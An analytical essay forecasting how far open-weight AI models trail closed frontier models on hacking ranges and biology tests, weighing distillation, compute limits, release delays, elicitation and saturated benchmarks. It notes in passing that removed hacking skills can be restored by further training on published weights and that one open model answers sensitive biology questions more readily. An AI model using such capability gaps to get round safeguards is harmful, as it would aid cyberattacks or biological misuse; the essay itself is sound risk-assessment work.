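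Open-weight models are still behind on Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had reported on by 1 December. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, presumably the same one, so the lag there is already more than two months. Adding 4 to 7 months to September gives a forecast of January to April 2027 for the first open-weight solution. The late end is less certain because nobody yet knows how hard this jump in capability will be to copy.

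### What could change the lag

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can shorten the lag. It also makes progress in open models depend on closed ones, since copying can't start until the stronger model is available. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. If a closed model refuses to write exploits, its outputs contain few examples to learn from. Better safeguards on closed models could therefore lengthen the lag in hacking without changing it in ordinary programming.

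Compute limits should lengthen the lag, especially for Chinese developers, who release most of the leading open-weight models, but the effect so far looks small. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ versus 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP), although its GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 still came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Even if better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, an 11-fold saving would take 16 months. Distillation or better post-training may explain why Kimi K2.5 caught up faster than that, or the estimates may be wrong.

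Withholding a model changes the measured lag even if developers' capabilities stay the same. If a closed developer finishes a model in January, releases it in May and sees an open-weight match in September, the lag is four months by release date and eight by completion date. Longer delays would make open-weight developers appear to catch up when the lag is measured by release date. Governments can also restrict access, as in a US directive of June 2026, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, that required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company then disabled them for everyone. If an open-weight developer stopped publishing weights, it would have no open-weight match for any later capability level.

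Developers can also hold back a single skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing the model's weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and anyone with the weights could train it further on hacking.

Weak elicitation makes the lag look too long. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai, the model's developer, recommends. Relying on the developer's own results can make the lag look too short. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which implies a lag of at most two months. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, the model scored well below Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of more than four months.

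### Does the hacking lag apply to biology?

AISI says that its results support no conclusions about other capabilities, and there is little evidence from other sources. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. General indices don't resolve the question, because they show a longer lag than the hacking scores do for GLM-5.2 but a shorter one for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

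Saturated tests are a particular problem in biology. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that includes biology, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. The lag looks close to zero because the test can no longer distinguish between the models. The gap is much larger on ExploitBench, where the same report gives 21% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

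The Virology Capabilities Test has a related weakness. The closed models' score rose only from 43.8% to 48.3% between April 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, an error of one standard error (2.8 points) moves the estimated lag by about six months.

The lag in biology could also differ from the lag in hacking. Open-weight developers can train models for hacking more easily than for laboratory advice, because a program can't readily check laboratory advice. Developers can also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models did. Until someone runs open and closed models from known dates on the same unsaturated biology test, a biology forecast could start with the hacking lag of 4 to 7 months and widen the range on both sides.
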